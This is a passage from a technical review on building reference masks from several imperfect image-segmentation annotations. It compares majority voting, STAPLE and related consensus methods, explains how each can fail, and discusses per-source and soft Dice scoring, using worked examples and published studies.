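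Sources that missed an object also distort its outline, because they vote "background" on every pixel of it. If two of five annotators missed a lesion, the consensus includes only the pixels that all three others marked. Hamzaoui and colleagues propose dropping a separate region if fewer than half of the sources marked it, and otherwise drawing its outline from only the sources that did. On brain scans from 15 people with multiple sclerosis, the method's masks agreed with the individual annotators only slightly better than a majority vote did. The idea is still useful where objects are small and easy to overlook.

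Thin parts are especially likely to be lost in a vote. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* finds that the noisier the labels, the rounder the optimal mask. In *Full segmentation annotations of 3D time-lapse microscopy images of MDA231 cells*, Melnikova and Matula (2025) study cancer cells with long, thin protrusions. They compare a majority vote among three human annotators with the "silver truth" from the Cell Tracking Challenge, a benchmark for cell segmentation. The silver truth is a majority vote among programs that earlier participants submitted. In the first image sequence, the silver masks had 19% more volume than the human ones but were narrower in the plane of the image, and the protrusions were missing. Despite this loss, the silver masks overlapped expert reference masks almost as much as the human vote did (0.739 versus 0.752), though their average Hausdorff distance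 was about 50% larger. The programs may all have missed the protrusions, or the vote may have removed them.

### What more voters can fix

If K is odd and each source is wrong on a pixel with probability p, independently of the others, the vote is wrong when more than half of them are. For three sources, that probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 10%, this gives 2.8%, and the same calculation for five sources gives 0.86%. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that something in the images, such as a shadow, makes all the sources wrong on the same 5% of pixels, and that they make independent errors on the rest, so that each source is still wrong on 10% of pixels overall.

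| Voters | Error if all mistakes are independent | Error if all sources are wrong together on 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.0% |

No number of voters takes the error in the last column below 5%. Five are already about as good as a hundred.

Adding voters can make the result worse. The formula assumes that each source is right more often than wrong, which may not hold where an edge is misleading. If each source is wrong about a pixel 60% of the time, a majority vote of three sources is wrong 65% of the time and a vote of five is wrong 68%.

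The choice of additional sources therefore matters more than their number. Adding ten crowd workers who correct the same draft that A and B corrected would probably keep the shadow by twelve votes to one. Adding two specialists who start from a blank image and leave the shadow out, as C did, would remove it by three votes to two.

A small error rate can also lower Dice a lot. In an image of 128 × 128 pixels with an object of 80 pixels, a majority vote of five annotators with independent errors of 10% would label about 140 background pixels as object, more than the object contains. A perfect prediction would score about 0.53 against this reference. A simulation by He of five annotators on images of this size gave a similar result. The Dice of the majority vote fell from 0.93 when the object filled 29% of the image to 0.56 when it filled 0.5%. This is too pessimistic for people, because the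 simulation flips pixels at random all over the background, while human annotators make most of their independent errors near the edge of the object.

### Non-expert contours for radiotherapy

The best-known test of how many non-experts can stand in for experts comes from C3RO, an online challenge in which doctors outlined tumours and organs on CT scans for radiotherapy planning. *E pluribus unum* (Lin, Wahid and colleagues, 2023) analysed the contours that 221 participants drew on scans of five patients. The 28 structures included tumours, the surrounding tissue to be irradiated, and organs such as the heart, brainstem and salivary glands. Participants counted as experts if they had helped write national guidelines or were recognised specialists in the type of cancer concerned. The others generally had relevant training too, since 76% of all participants were practising radiation oncologists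 and another 18% were in training.

For each structure, Lin and colleagues used STAPLE rather than a plain vote to combine the experts' contours into one mask and the non-experts' into another, then computed the Dice between the two. Their threshold for an acceptable result was the median Dice between pairs of individual experts. They then drew random groups of 2 to 25 non-experts to find the smallest group whose consensus reached that threshold.

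| Case | Experts | Non-experts | Structures that passed with all non-experts | Smallest group that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 8 | 124 | 7 of 7 | 2–4 |
| Sarcoma | 5 | 61 | 2 of 3 | 3–5 |
| Head and neck | 15 | 66 | 9 of 11 | 3–5 |
| Gynaecological | 5 | 44 | 4 of 4 | 3–5 |
| Gastrointestinal | 4 | 26 | 2 of 3 | 3 |

Two to five non-experts were enough for most structures, but the threshold is rather lenient. Combining contours cancels individual errors in both groups, so two consensus masks will agree more easily than two individual experts do. A harder test would be whether the non-experts' consensus matches the experts' consensus as closely as a single expert does.

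The four failures were the genitals, the brainstem, one of the target volumes in the gastrointestinal case, and the high-risk target volume in the head and neck. The first three had passed with three non-experts but failed with everyone included. For seven structures, the Dice fell as the group grew, often steeply. Lin and colleagues found that where the non-experts' consensus did poorly it was too large, and suggest that people draw wider when they are unsure. A bigger group doesn't remove that shared error. STAPLE may have made it worse, since He found that it tends to include more than a majority vote does. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* describes the public release of the data, so it should be possible to repeat the analysis with a plain vote.

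In the head and neck case, the quality of the non-experts mattered more than their number. Lin and colleagues sorted them into three groups of 22 by how closely they matched the expert consensus. The consensus of the worst group passed on 7 of 11 structures, that of the middle group on 9 and that of the best group on all 11, compared with 9 for all 66 non-experts together. This comparison is partly circular, because Lin and colleagues used the expert consensus both to form the groups and to score them. But skill did carry over between cases, with a correlation of 0.63 between the scores of the 27 non-experts who outlined both the breast and the head and neck case. A project could therefore test people on a few images that have expert masks, then choose the voters, or weight them by skill, for the rest.

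### Other crowds

Using three annotators also helped with the cancer cells. Against the expert masks, Melnikova and Matula's annotators had mean IoUs of 0.693, 0.736 and 0.664, and their majority vote had 0.752. One annotator drew masks that were too large and another drew them too small, so their errors partly cancelled. The gain over the best annotator is small, but there was little room for more. The expert masks are a majority opinion of three people, whose own masks score only 0.742 against it on average.

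In *BMD-45*, annotators agreed strongly on vehicle type, with a multi-rater kappa of about 0.86, but their consensus still missed vehicles. Compared with expert labels, it had 15.7% false negatives and 5.9% false positives. All the annotators started from the same machine-drawn boxes, which they could adjust but didn't delete. A vehicle that the machine missed was in the consensus only if people added it, which may well explain why misses were the more common error.

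The underwater images would probably give a similar result. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues gathered between 11 and 36 annotations per image, far more than most projects can collect. A vote would help with the clear images, where only about a third of the volunteers drew a clearly visible object with great care. It would also discard the LEGO baseboard, which only a minority had outlined. In cloudy water, though, a vote would remove any object that fewer than half of the volunteers marked, even if those who marked it drew it well.

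### When a vote is good enough

Majority voting is a sensible default if there are at least three about equally good sources that worked separately from a blank image, and the object has one true outline and isn't too thin. He recommends it for up to ten annotators, especially for small structures, though the evidence comes from synthetic images of ellipses. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), models trained on majority-vote labels did better than models trained on STAPLE labels, but the labels were vehicle types, not masks. A vote is also easy to check, because anyone can count it.

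If the image or the definition allows two answers, voting keeps only one. Suppose five people outline a mirror whose glass covers 80 pixels and whose frame covers another 20, and three of them include the frame. A model that marks the glass and the frame gets a Dice score of 1.0, and a model that marks only the glass gets 0.889. If one of those three had left out the frame, the scores would be swapped. Both models' answers are valid, and the reference is the same whether the vote was 3 to 2 or 5 to 0.

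When an object has several doubtful parts, voting can produce a segmentation that no annotator drew. If there are three doubtful parts and each of three annotators includes a different pair, every part gets two votes and the consensus includes all three. Saving the number of votes for each pixel takes very little storage and records the disagreement, which a soft reference can then use.

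## Combining annotations by estimated reliability

A majority vote gives a careful specialist and a careless crowd worker the same weight. Weighting each source by its accuracy would be better, but nobody can measure that accuracy without the true mask. Reliability methods try to get around this by estimating the true mask and each source's accuracy together.

### Error rates without known answers

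Doctors who take the same patient's history sometimes record different answers to the same question. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. They used expectation–maximisation (EM), which starts with a guess at the error rates, calculates how probable each possible true answer is, and uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way of finding the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable, but later work on masks found it less reliable than they suggested.

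Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the model favors a category chosen by only one of three annotators. Annotators 1 and 2 put an item in category 1, and annotator 3 puts it in category 2. Annotator 1 chooses category 1 for 75% of the items that belong there and for 40% of the others, so this answer multiplies the odds of category 1 by 0.75 / 0.40, or about 1.9. Annotator 2's answer multiplies them by about 2.2. Annotator 3 chooses category 2 for 80% of the items that belong there and for 10% of the others, so this answer divides the odds of category 1 by 8. Only 20% of all items belong to category 1, which lowers its odds further. Its final probability is 0.11. If the two categories were equally common, it would be 0.34.

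A biased annotator can be useful in this model. If someone marks far too much, their marks are weak evidence, but the places they leave blank are almost certainly background. An annotator whose answers are unrelated to the truth multiplies the odds by 1, which has no effect. The model fails when too many annotators are consistently wrong, because it then "cannot separate the truth from the lies", as Passonneau and Carpenter put it. Honest errors, such as several annotators mislabelling the same shadow, can cause the same failure.

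### The STAPLE model

The same two calculations work for masks if each pixel is treated as an item with two categories, object and background. Warfield, Zou and Wells derived this version in *Validation of Image Segmentation and Expert Quality with an Expectation-Maximization Algorithm* (2002) and named it STAPLE in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (2004). Medical imaging adopted it under that name.

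STAPLE describes each source k by its sensitivity p_k, the probability that it marks a true object pixel, and its specificity q_k, the probability that it leaves a true background pixel unmarked. It also uses a prior w, which is the probability, without considering the masks, that a pixel belongs to the object. Many users set w to the average share of the image that the sources marked.

The model assumes that the sources make independent errors, given the true mask. In its basic form it also treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated and gives each source the same p and q everywhere in the image. The 2004 version had an optional term linking neighbouring pixels, but Hamzaoui and colleagues report that most widely used implementations leave it out.

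The first step calculates, for each pixel, the probability W that it belongs to the object:

a = w × (p_k for each source that marked it) × (1 − p_k for each source that didn't)

b = (1 − w) × (1 − q_k for each source that marked it) × (q_k for each source that didn't)

W = a / (a + b)

The second step recalculates the reliabilities, with each pixel counting as object to the degree W:

p_k = (sum of W over the pixels that k marked) / (sum of W over all pixels)

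q_k = (sum of 1 − W over the pixels that k left unmarked) / (sum of 1 − W over all pixels)

If W were always exactly 0 or 1, these would be the ordinary sensitivity and specificity. The procedure usually starts by treating all sources as equally good and nearly infallible, for instance with every p and q set to 0.99. The consensus mask consists of the pixels with W of at least 0.5. The log-likelihood, the sum of ln(a + b) over all pixels, measures how well a solution explains the masks. It can't fall from one round to the next, but it may not reach its highest possible value.

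Warfield and colleagues tested the 2002 version on an artificial 256 × 256 pixel image containing a square. One simulated expert marked the square exactly, another marked it 10 columns too far left, and the third 10 columns too far right. STAPLE recovered the square and correctly estimated a sensitivity of 1.0 for the exact expert and 0.88 for the other two. A majority vote would also have recovered the square, since every pixel inside it has at least two votes and every pixel outside it has at most one. The test therefore shows that STAPLE's reliability estimates can be right, but not that its mask is better than a majority vote's. If both inaccurate experts had shifted the square the same way, STAPLE would have rated them perfect and given the exact expert a lower rating.

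On a real prostate scan that one expert had outlined five times, STAPLE produced a result that no simple vote could. It kept the pixels that at least three of the five outlines included, plus some that only two included, if it rated those two outlines highly. But nobody knew the true outline, so it isn't clear that the extra pixels belonged there.

### The shadow under STAPLE

In the invented example, sources A and B mark pixels 1 to 24 and source C marks pixels 1 to 18. The average marked share is (24 + 24 + 18) / 300, so w = 0.22. The masks contain only three patterns: 18 pixels that all three sources marked, 6 (pixels 19 to 24) that only A and B marked, and 76 that nobody marked. The result depends on how the six disputed pixels are labelled.

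| | W for pixels 19–24 | Specificity of A and B | Sensitivity of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| After round 1 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.757 |
| After round 2 | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 0.750 |

STAPLE's estimated segmentation is 1 to 24, which includes the shadow. It estimates that A and B are perfect, although their true specificity is 0.95, and that C's sensitivity is 0.75, although the true value is 0.90. Against this reference, model Y scores 1.0 and model X scores 0.909, the same as with a majority vote.

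In the rival solution, C is perfect and the object is pixels 1 to 18. Its log-likelihood is about −90.6, compared with −68.7 if the object is pixels 1 to 24, so under the model the masks are about three billion times more probable if the shadow is part of the object. The procedure reaches the rival solution only if C's sensitivity starts at exactly 1. Even with starting error rates of 1% for C and 20% for A and B, the probability that the disputed pixels belong to the object rises from 0.04 to 0.46 to 0.96 in three rounds.

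Nearly all of that gap comes from B. With only A and C, the two solutions have nearly equal log-likelihoods (−68.87 and −68.89). B's mask is an exact copy of A's, but the model counts it as new evidence because it assumes independent errors.

Better estimates of reliability wouldn't help either. Given the correct values (a specificity of 0.95 for A and B and a sensitivity of 0.90 for C), the model still assigns the shadow pixels a probability of 0.92. It wrongly assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. Independent errors that rare would almost never fall on the same background pixel, so the model treats the agreement of A and B as strong evidence for the object.

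The perfect ratings for A and B are also typical. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) points out that EM often gives error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are seldom plausible. Their software for the Dawid–Skene model instead starts each annotator with imaginary earlier answers, by default 4.8 right and 3.2 wrong for each of two categories. Adding these to the example lowers A's and B's sensitivity to 0.90 and C's to 0.71. These ratings look more plausible, but their order is the same and the shadow still has a probability of 0.98.

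### Why STAPLE often amounts to a vote

Ten years after STAPLE got its name, Van Leemput and Sabuncu, in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth*, showed that it often reproduces a simple operation. Instead of searching for the best reliabilities, they averaged over all possible values, which can be done with an exact formula, and so obtained the probability of any candidate mask directly. They found two situations in which the odds that a pixel belongs to the object depend almost entirely on the share f of sources that marked it:

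log-odds ≈ s × f + o

Here s and o are the same for every pixel, so STAPLE keeps every pixel where f exceeds some threshold, regardless of which annotators marked it. Like a vote, this is equivalent to averaging the masks and thresholding the average.

Weighting sources by their estimated reliability makes little difference when there are many of them, because individual differences average out and any ten annotators carry about as much weight as any other ten. It also makes little difference with only a few sources if they all agree on large areas of the image. Most images have such areas, such as empty corners that everyone leaves blank. Every source is counted as correct there, so they all look about equally reliable.

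Van Leemput and Sabuncu checked this on brain MRI scans. They used a registration program to warp hand-drawn masks of ten brain structures from other people's scans onto each test scan, and treated each warped mask as a source. They then found the threshold at which the average mask best matched STAPLE's result. The table gives that threshold, with the Dice score between the thresholded mask and STAPLE's mask in brackets.

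| Sources | All pixels | Unanimous pixels excluded | Unanimous pixels excluded, with a prior for better-than-random sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 (1.00) | 0.41 (0.89) | 0.45 (0.91) |
| 15 | 0.17 (0.99) | 0.46 (0.98) | 0.46 (0.98) |
| 37 | 0.14 (1.00) | 0.44 (0.99) | 0.43 (0.99) |

With all pixels included, STAPLE was equivalent to a vote with a low threshold. It marked a pixel as foreground if at least two of five sources did, and the threshold was about three with 15 sources and five or six with 37. As sources are added, the result moves toward the union of all the masks.

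He repeated the comparison on synthetic ellipses with 3 to 30 simulated annotators. STAPLE matched a thresholded average at a Dice of at least 0.98 with seven or more annotators, and at least 0.995 with ten or more. With three annotators the match was exact, but the threshold was 0.17, so a single vote was enough and STAPLE had returned the union. With seven or more, the threshold stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, whereas on the brain scans it had kept falling. This is probably because He's annotators also make stray marks far from the object, so a single mark is weaker evidence than when the sources disagree only near the edge.

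### How empty background lowers the threshold

If all K sources have the same p and q, STAPLE's rule for the share of votes v / K that a pixel needs is

v / K > [ln(q / (1 − p)) + (1 / K) × ln((1 − w) / w)] / [ln(p / (1 − q)) + ln(q / (1 − p))]

Suppose the object has 20 pixels, and each source misses two of them and wrongly marks two background pixels. Each source then has a specificity of 0.975 in an image of 100 pixels, but 0.9998 in an image of 10,000 pixels.

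| | Image of 100 pixels | Image of 10,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed with 5 sources | 3 | 2 |
| Votes needed with 37 sources | 15 | 9 |

The annotators haven't changed, and the extra pixels are empty. Accepting two votes out of five would still be right if errors were spread evenly and independently over the 9,980 background pixels, because two sources would almost never get the same pixel wrong by accident. But real errors cluster around the edge of the object, where two people can easily make the same mistake. Including the easy background far from the object makes every source seem more reliable on the hard pixels than it is.

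Hamzaoui and colleagues worked out how STAPLE's consensus changes as the background grows without limit. In the version that chooses a definite mask directly, the consensus tends to the union of all the masks. In the usual version, it depends on the prior, w. One vote is eventually enough to include a pixel if w is fixed at 0.5, while two votes are eventually enough, however many sources there are, if w is set to the average marked share. In one example, they ran STAPLE on the same seven masks in a 67 × 61 pixel image and a 640 × 640 pixel image. The consensus from the small image was smaller, with more pixels left uncertain.

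This can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose that two specialists, D and E, join the panel and both mark exactly pixels 1 to 20. The shadow now has two votes out of five, and a majority vote leaves it out whatever the size of the image. The log-likelihoods of the two candidate solutions under STAPLE are these:

| Object | Image of 100 pixels | Image of 10,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
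| 1–20 (the truth) | −88.3 | −221.4 |
| 1–24 (with the shadow) | −90.5 | −204.0 |

The truth fits better than the shadow in the small image, but the shadow fits much better in the large one, where A and B would be extremely unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance. From its usual starting point, STAPLE would still stop at 1 to 20 in the large image, but only because it gets stuck there.

Users can also change the cut-off on W. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* reports a cut-off of 0.95, the default in the SimpleITK software, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* used 0.999. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to these values has a modest effect. In the large image of the earlier table, with five equally good sources, a pixel with two votes has W of about 0.976, which passes at 0.95 and fails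 at 0.999. Even the stricter cut-off therefore raises the number of votes needed by only one.

### When STAPLE settles on a wrong solution

With few sources, the masks give little information about which sources are reliable, and several different solutions may fit them almost equally well. Van Leemput and Sabuncu often found this with five sources. They reran STAPLE from a grid of 100 starting points, excluding unanimous pixels and using a prior that favors better-than-random sources, and found a better solution than the usual start had given in 23% of cases. Their direct search over masks improved on STAPLE's mask by 11.85 log units on average, which corresponds to a mask more than 100,000 times as probable. With 37 sources, the average improvement was only 0.15.

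Excluding the unanimous pixels without adding a prior could invert the best-fitting solution. Roughly half of the remaining pixels belong to the object, so w is close to 0.5 and nothing in the model distinguishes object from background. A solution that labels every object pixel as background and rates every good annotator as very poor then fits the masks about as well. In more than 20% of the cases with 15 or 37 sources, this inverted solution fitted best, and STAPLE gave sensible masks only because it failed to find the optimum. With five sources, it missed the optimum 55% of the time, and the prior favoured the wrong solution in 46% of the cases. Adding a prior that sources are better than random removed the inversion in every case.

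He reports a much higher failure rate on the ellipses, where 95% of starting points ended more than one log unit below the best result, whatever the number of annotators. But he used 20 starting points, so 95% is every run except the best one. He varied the starting points by setting the prior w to values between 0.1 and 0.9. If w then stayed fixed during the run, as in the original STAPLE, the 20 runs were maximising 20 different functions, and their likelihoods aren't comparable. The failure rate would then measure sensitivity to the prior more than how often runs get stuck.

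The best and worst STAPLE runs differed by about 0.54 in Dice with three or five annotators, but by only 0.03 with ten. A single run on three masks could therefore give a very poor reference without warning, and few projects have ten annotators.

### Small objects

In the simulation of five annotators where majority voting lost accuracy as the object shrank, He also ran STAPLE, which did almost as well as voting for large objects and far worse for small ones. The last column, which is not from He's results, gives the share of the background that STAPLE's mask would have to include to get that score if it also contained the whole object.

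| Object's share of the image | Dice of majority vote | Dice of STAPLE | Background that would explain STAPLE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.1% | 0.932 | 0.911 | 8% |
| 19.6% | 0.919 | 0.864 | 8% |
| 9.3% | 0.885 | 0.431 | 27% |
| 4.9% | 0.841 | 0.281 | 26% |
| 1.9% | 0.746 | 0.143 | 23% |
| 0.9% | 0.610 | 0.080 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 0.556 | 0.046 | 21% |

He explains the drop as a collapse toward an all-background mask. He argues that with few object pixels, the estimated sensitivities fall, which lowers W for the object pixels, which lowers the sensitivities further. This doesn't quite work algebraically, because sensitivity is a ratio, and when W falls, its numerator and denominator both shrink.

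A collapse to an empty mask doesn't fit the scores well, since it would give a Dice of 0, not 0.281. A nearly empty mask could reach 0.281 by keeping 16% of the object and nothing else, but it would have to keep only about 2% of the smallest object, and it is hard to see why the share should fall so steadily. A low threshold explains the scores more naturally. If STAPLE keeps the whole object plus scattered false marks from a quarter or a fifth of the background, the scores follow from the size of the object alone. With five annotators who each wrongly mark 10% of the background, at least one vote falls on 41% of it and at least two votes fall on 8%. The shares of background that fit the small objects' scores lie between these, as they would if one vote were enough from some annotators but not from others. In He's other experiment, STAPLE was also more inclusive than voting, whereas a collapse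 would make it less inclusive.

The scores alone don't show whether the STAPLE masks collapsed or gained many false marks. The code is public, so anyone could check by counting the pixels in the masks. A collapse would call for a prior that protects the object, while many false marks would call for a higher threshold or a smaller image.

For real annotators the loss should be much smaller either way. People err mostly along the outline, not at random across the image, so a threshold that is too low widens the mask instead of adding scattered specks. A reference that is one pixel too wide all the way round still has a Dice of 0.94 for a disc with a radius of 16 pixels, which fills 4.9% of He's image, and 0.82 for the smallest disc, with a radius of 5 pixels. This error favours models that draw wide masks, but it is much smaller than the one in the table. He's advice against using STAPLE for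 objects that fill less than 10% of the image is probably too strict for careful outlines in a tightly cropped image, but it seems sound for images labelled pixel by pixel by people who click carelessly.

### Remedies

The most common fix is to leave out the unanimous pixels. In Van Leemput and Sabuncu's experiment, this raised the threshold from between 0.14 and 0.30 to between 0.41 and 0.46, close to a majority vote. It works only if enough disagreement remains to learn from. In the invented example, only pixels 19 to 24 remain, and A and B marked all of them while C marked none, so the masks contain no information about who is right. W equals the new prior, 2/3, and the shadow stays in because two of the three sources marked it.

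He recommends excluding unanimous pixels, running STAPLE from at least ten starting points, and keeping the result with the highest likelihood. Trying several starting points is a good way to find out whether the answer depends on the start, but choosing the result by likelihood is riskier. In the invented image of 10,000 pixels with specialists D and E, it would replace the right mask with the one that includes the shadow. If the unanimous pixels are excluded and there is no prior for better-than-random sources, it would sometimes pick the inverted mask. He also advises checking whether the estimated sensitivities and specificities are plausible, which takes little effort. For example, a specificity of exactly 1.0 for a crowd worker is suspicious.

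#### Reliability that varies across the image

An annotator may be good at one end of an organ and bad at the other. Asman and Landman's Spatial STAPLE therefore estimates each annotator's reliability separately in a window around each pixel. Where a window contains little information, it keeps the estimates stable by pulling them toward the annotator's average over the whole image.

In He's test of this, three of six simulated annotators were good on the left half of the image and poor on the right, and the other three were the reverse. Majority voting scored a Dice of 0.789, ordinary STAPLE 0.504 and Spatial STAPLE 0.442. Ordinary STAPLE cannot succeed here because all six annotators have the same average sensitivity (about 0.78) and specificity (0.89), so it gives them the same weight. In He's view, the spatial version does worse still because the pull toward that misleading average spoils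 its local estimates. A weaker pull might fix this. The test used only one artificial layout, and He notes that Asman and Landman found clear benefits from the spatial version on CT scans of the head and neck.

#### Annotators who draw too wide

Sensitivity and specificity are clumsy descriptions of someone who always draws two pixels outside the edge. Warfield, Zou and Wells, in *Validation of Image Segmentation by Estimating Rater Bias and Variance*, replaced the yes-or-no label of each pixel with its distance from the annotator's outline, positive on one side and negative on the other. The distance s that annotator i gives to pixel j is modelled as

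s_ij = τ_j + β_i + ε_ij

where τ_j is the true distance, β_i is the annotator's constant bias and ε_ij is random variation whose size depends on the annotator. EM again alternates between the true distances and the annotators' parameters. An annotator with large random variation gets less weight, and the estimate of the truth subtracts everyone's bias.

In their test, the method recovered the biases of ten simulated annotators almost exactly (±9.997), but five had a bias of +10 and five had a bias of −10, so the biases cancelled out. As with the bias estimates for the prostate outlines, the method can't detect whether everyone draws too wide, because adding 3 to everyone's bias and subtracting 3 from every true distance leaves the data unchanged. In the invented example, with the pixels in a row and all sources weighted equally, it would put the edge at the average position, after pixel 22.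 A and B would get a bias of +2 and C a bias of −4, when the true values are +4, +4 and −2.

#### A consensus that ignores the background

Hamzaoui and colleagues showed that if each source has a single accuracy, equal for object and background, and w is 0.5, STAPLE's choice of pixels becomes a majority vote and the size of the image stops mattering. That removes the problem by giving up most of what distinguishes STAPLE. Their own method, MACCHIatO, drops the model of reliability altogether. It looks for the mask M with the smallest total squared distance from the sources' masks:

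sum over all sources k of (1 − IoU(M, S_k))²

where S_k is the mask from source k. Adding empty background changes nothing, and the same is true of a version with Dice in place of IoU. Checking every possible mask would take far too long, so the algorithm starts from the union and removes groups of pixels, starts again from the core and adds them, and keeps the better result. On their data, the consensus masks were between those of majority voting and STAPLE in size.

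For A, B and C, with the pixels in a row, the method gives pixels 1 to 22, a compromise between 18 and 24 that cuts the shadow in half. Y still leads X narrowly, by 0.957 to 0.952. With D and E added, the method gives pixels 1 to 21, and X leads by 0.976 to 0.933 whether the image has 100 pixels or 10,000. But the method treats all sources alike, so a careless annotator counts as much as a careful one.

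#### Using the image as well

All of these methods use only the masks. He also trained a neural network that takes the image along with the masks of five annotators. It reached a Dice of 0.999, against 0.836 for majority voting and 0.817 for STAPLE, and gave the lowest weight to the annotator who sometimes labelled at random. But the test was easy. The object in the synthetic images has a brightness of 0.7 on a background of 0, with random noise of 0.08, so thresholding the brightness at 0.35 would find the object almost perfectly without any annotators. The network was also trained on the true masks of 400 images, which are unavailable when all annotations are imperfect. Using the image is still sensible, since a pixel's brightness could reveal that A and B had traced a shadow, but a network trained on masks that include shadows would probably learn to include them.

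### Where reliability weights are worth having

STAPLE is most useful when the sources differ a lot in quality and make their mistakes independently. Suppose that two specialists are each wrong on 5% of pixels and three crowd workers are each wrong on 30%, with all errors independent and equally likely on object and background pixels. A majority vote of the five is wrong on 4.7% of pixels, hardly better than one specialist. With the right weights, each specialist's vote counts about 3.5 times as much as a crowd worker's. The crowd workers then affect the result only when the specialists disagree, and the error falls to 2.3%.

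STAPLE can learn such weights from the masks alone if they contain enough disagreement. A single image rarely does, so STAPLE usually needs many images from the same annotators, and it is better to run it on all of them together. Weights estimated by testing annotators on a few images with expert masks don't depend on the annotators' errors being independent, but the rule for combining the weighted votes still assumes independence.

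Without such a check, a low score from STAPLE means only that a source disagrees with the others. In the 2002 paper, Warfield and colleagues compared a brain-tumour program with three experts. Two of the experts had estimated sensitivities above 0.998. The third had the highest specificity of all, but a sensitivity of 0.895, slightly below the program's 0.906. Warfield and colleagues concluded that the program had done better than this expert. That may be true, but source C would get the same kind of rating, with perfect specificity and poor sensitivity, for leaving out a shadow.

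When using STAPLE, it is worth also computing a majority vote and looking at the pixels where the two differ. Anyone publishing scores against a STAPLE reference should also report the prior, the cut-off on W and the size of the image region, since changing any of these can change the reference, and so the ranking of the models.

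## Scoring against each annotation separately

A consensus reference depends on a voting threshold or on STAPLE's settings, and a score against it doesn't show which sources disagreed with the model. Scoring each prediction against each annotation source separately avoids both problems. The evaluator then has to choose how to summarise the scores, and that choice can change the ranking as much as the choice of consensus method.

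### Summaries of the per-source scores

In the invented example, the Dice scores are these:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.909 | 0.947 |
| Model Y | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.952 | 0.857 | 1.000 |

Y has the better mean and maximum, and X has the better minimum.

The mean is the score a model would get on average if we picked one source at random and took its mask as the truth. This makes sense if the sources are equally credible and each adds information. A and B don't meet the second condition, because both corrected a draft by program P. If we count them as one source, the means are almost identical (0.9282 for X and 0.9286 for Y). If we keep both A and B and add specialists D and E, who both marked pixels 1 to 20, X leads by 0.953 to 0.935.

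The minimum makes sense if every source's mask is reasonable, because a good model should then not be far from any of them. It ranks X first, but only because X's mask lies between the sources' two outlines. A mask of pixels 1 to 21, which includes one shadow pixel, beats X with a minimum of 0.923. A single careless source can also determine the result. If a fourth source marked only pixels 1 to 5, X's minimum would be 0.400 and Y's 0.345, and a model that found only half of the object (pixels 1 to 10) would beat both with 0.588.

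The maximum suits objects with several valid answers, such as the mirror with or without its frame, and the SAM 3 benchmark uses it. *LAF-Based Evaluation and UTTL-Based Learning Strategies with MIATTs* (Yang, 2026) gives a similar rationale. It assumes that no single true mask exists and that each imperfect reference captures part of the answer, so a model that satisfies one reference is correct in that respect. But if the references contain errors, a model can get a perfect maximum by sharing the errors of one source, as Y does with A.

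It is best to publish the whole table, because an average would hide how the scores differ between sources. Y matches A and B perfectly but is clearly worse against C, which is a reason to check the provenance table. The same pattern can appear when a model learns one annotator's habits. The *PANTHER challenge report*, on a competition to segment pancreatic tumours in MRI scans, found that models often reproduced the contouring style of the annotator who had labelled the training data. Such a model scores high against that annotator and lower against the rest.

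Dice is 0/0 when both masks are empty, so scoring needs a rule for that case. If one of four radiologists marks a lung nodule and the others mark nothing, a model that matches the one radiologist's mask exactly gets a Dice of 1 against that mask and 0 against the other three, for a mean of 0.25. Software often counts 0/0 as 1, so a model that marks nothing gets 0 against the first mask and 1 against the other three, for a mean of 0.75.

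### Soft references

A soft reference keeps the disagreement in a single map by giving each pixel the fraction of sources that marked it. For A, B and C, pixels 1 to 18 have the value 1, pixels 19 to 24 have 2/3 and the rest have 0. The values add up to 22. The Dice score extends to such a map as follows:

soft Dice = 2 × (sum of the reference values on the pixels the model marked) / (number of pixels the model marked + sum of all reference values)

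X marked 18 pixels whose value is 1 and two whose value is 2/3, so its soft Dice is 2 × 19.33 / (20 + 22) = 0.921. Y's is 2 × 22 / (24 + 22) = 0.957.

These soft Dice scores are close to the means of the per-source scores (0.922 and 0.952) but not equal to them. Soft Dice is the sum of the numerators of the per-source Dice fractions divided by the sum of their denominators. It is therefore a weighted mean of the per-source scores, with each source's weight proportional to the size of its mask plus the size of the model's. For X, the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 44 : 44 : 38. Sources with larger masks count for more, which helps Y here because A and B have the larger masks.

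*On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* also notes that the two calculations give the same result when all the sources mark the same number of pixels, and nearly the same result when the sizes vary little. They can rank models in opposite orders when some sources mark nothing. In the nodule example, the soft Dice is 0.4 for the model that marks the nodule and 0 for the model that marks nothing, but the mean is 0.25 for the first model and 0.75 for the second.

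According to Yang, the gap arises because Dice is a curved function of the reference value, so averaging the references before scoring gives a different result from averaging the scores. Yang works this out for a single pixel, using a version of Dice that squares the terms in the denominator. The averaged reference gives the higher score when all the reference values are below about 1.73 times the predicted value, and the lower score when all are above that. This rule doesn't carry over to ordinary Dice on whole masks, since in the invented example the averaged reference lowers X's score and raises Y's. Cross-entropy, a common training objective, has no such gap because it is linear in the reference. For training, Yang recommends computing Dice per source by default, partly because this shows which source disagrees with the model. The advice seems right for scoring too.

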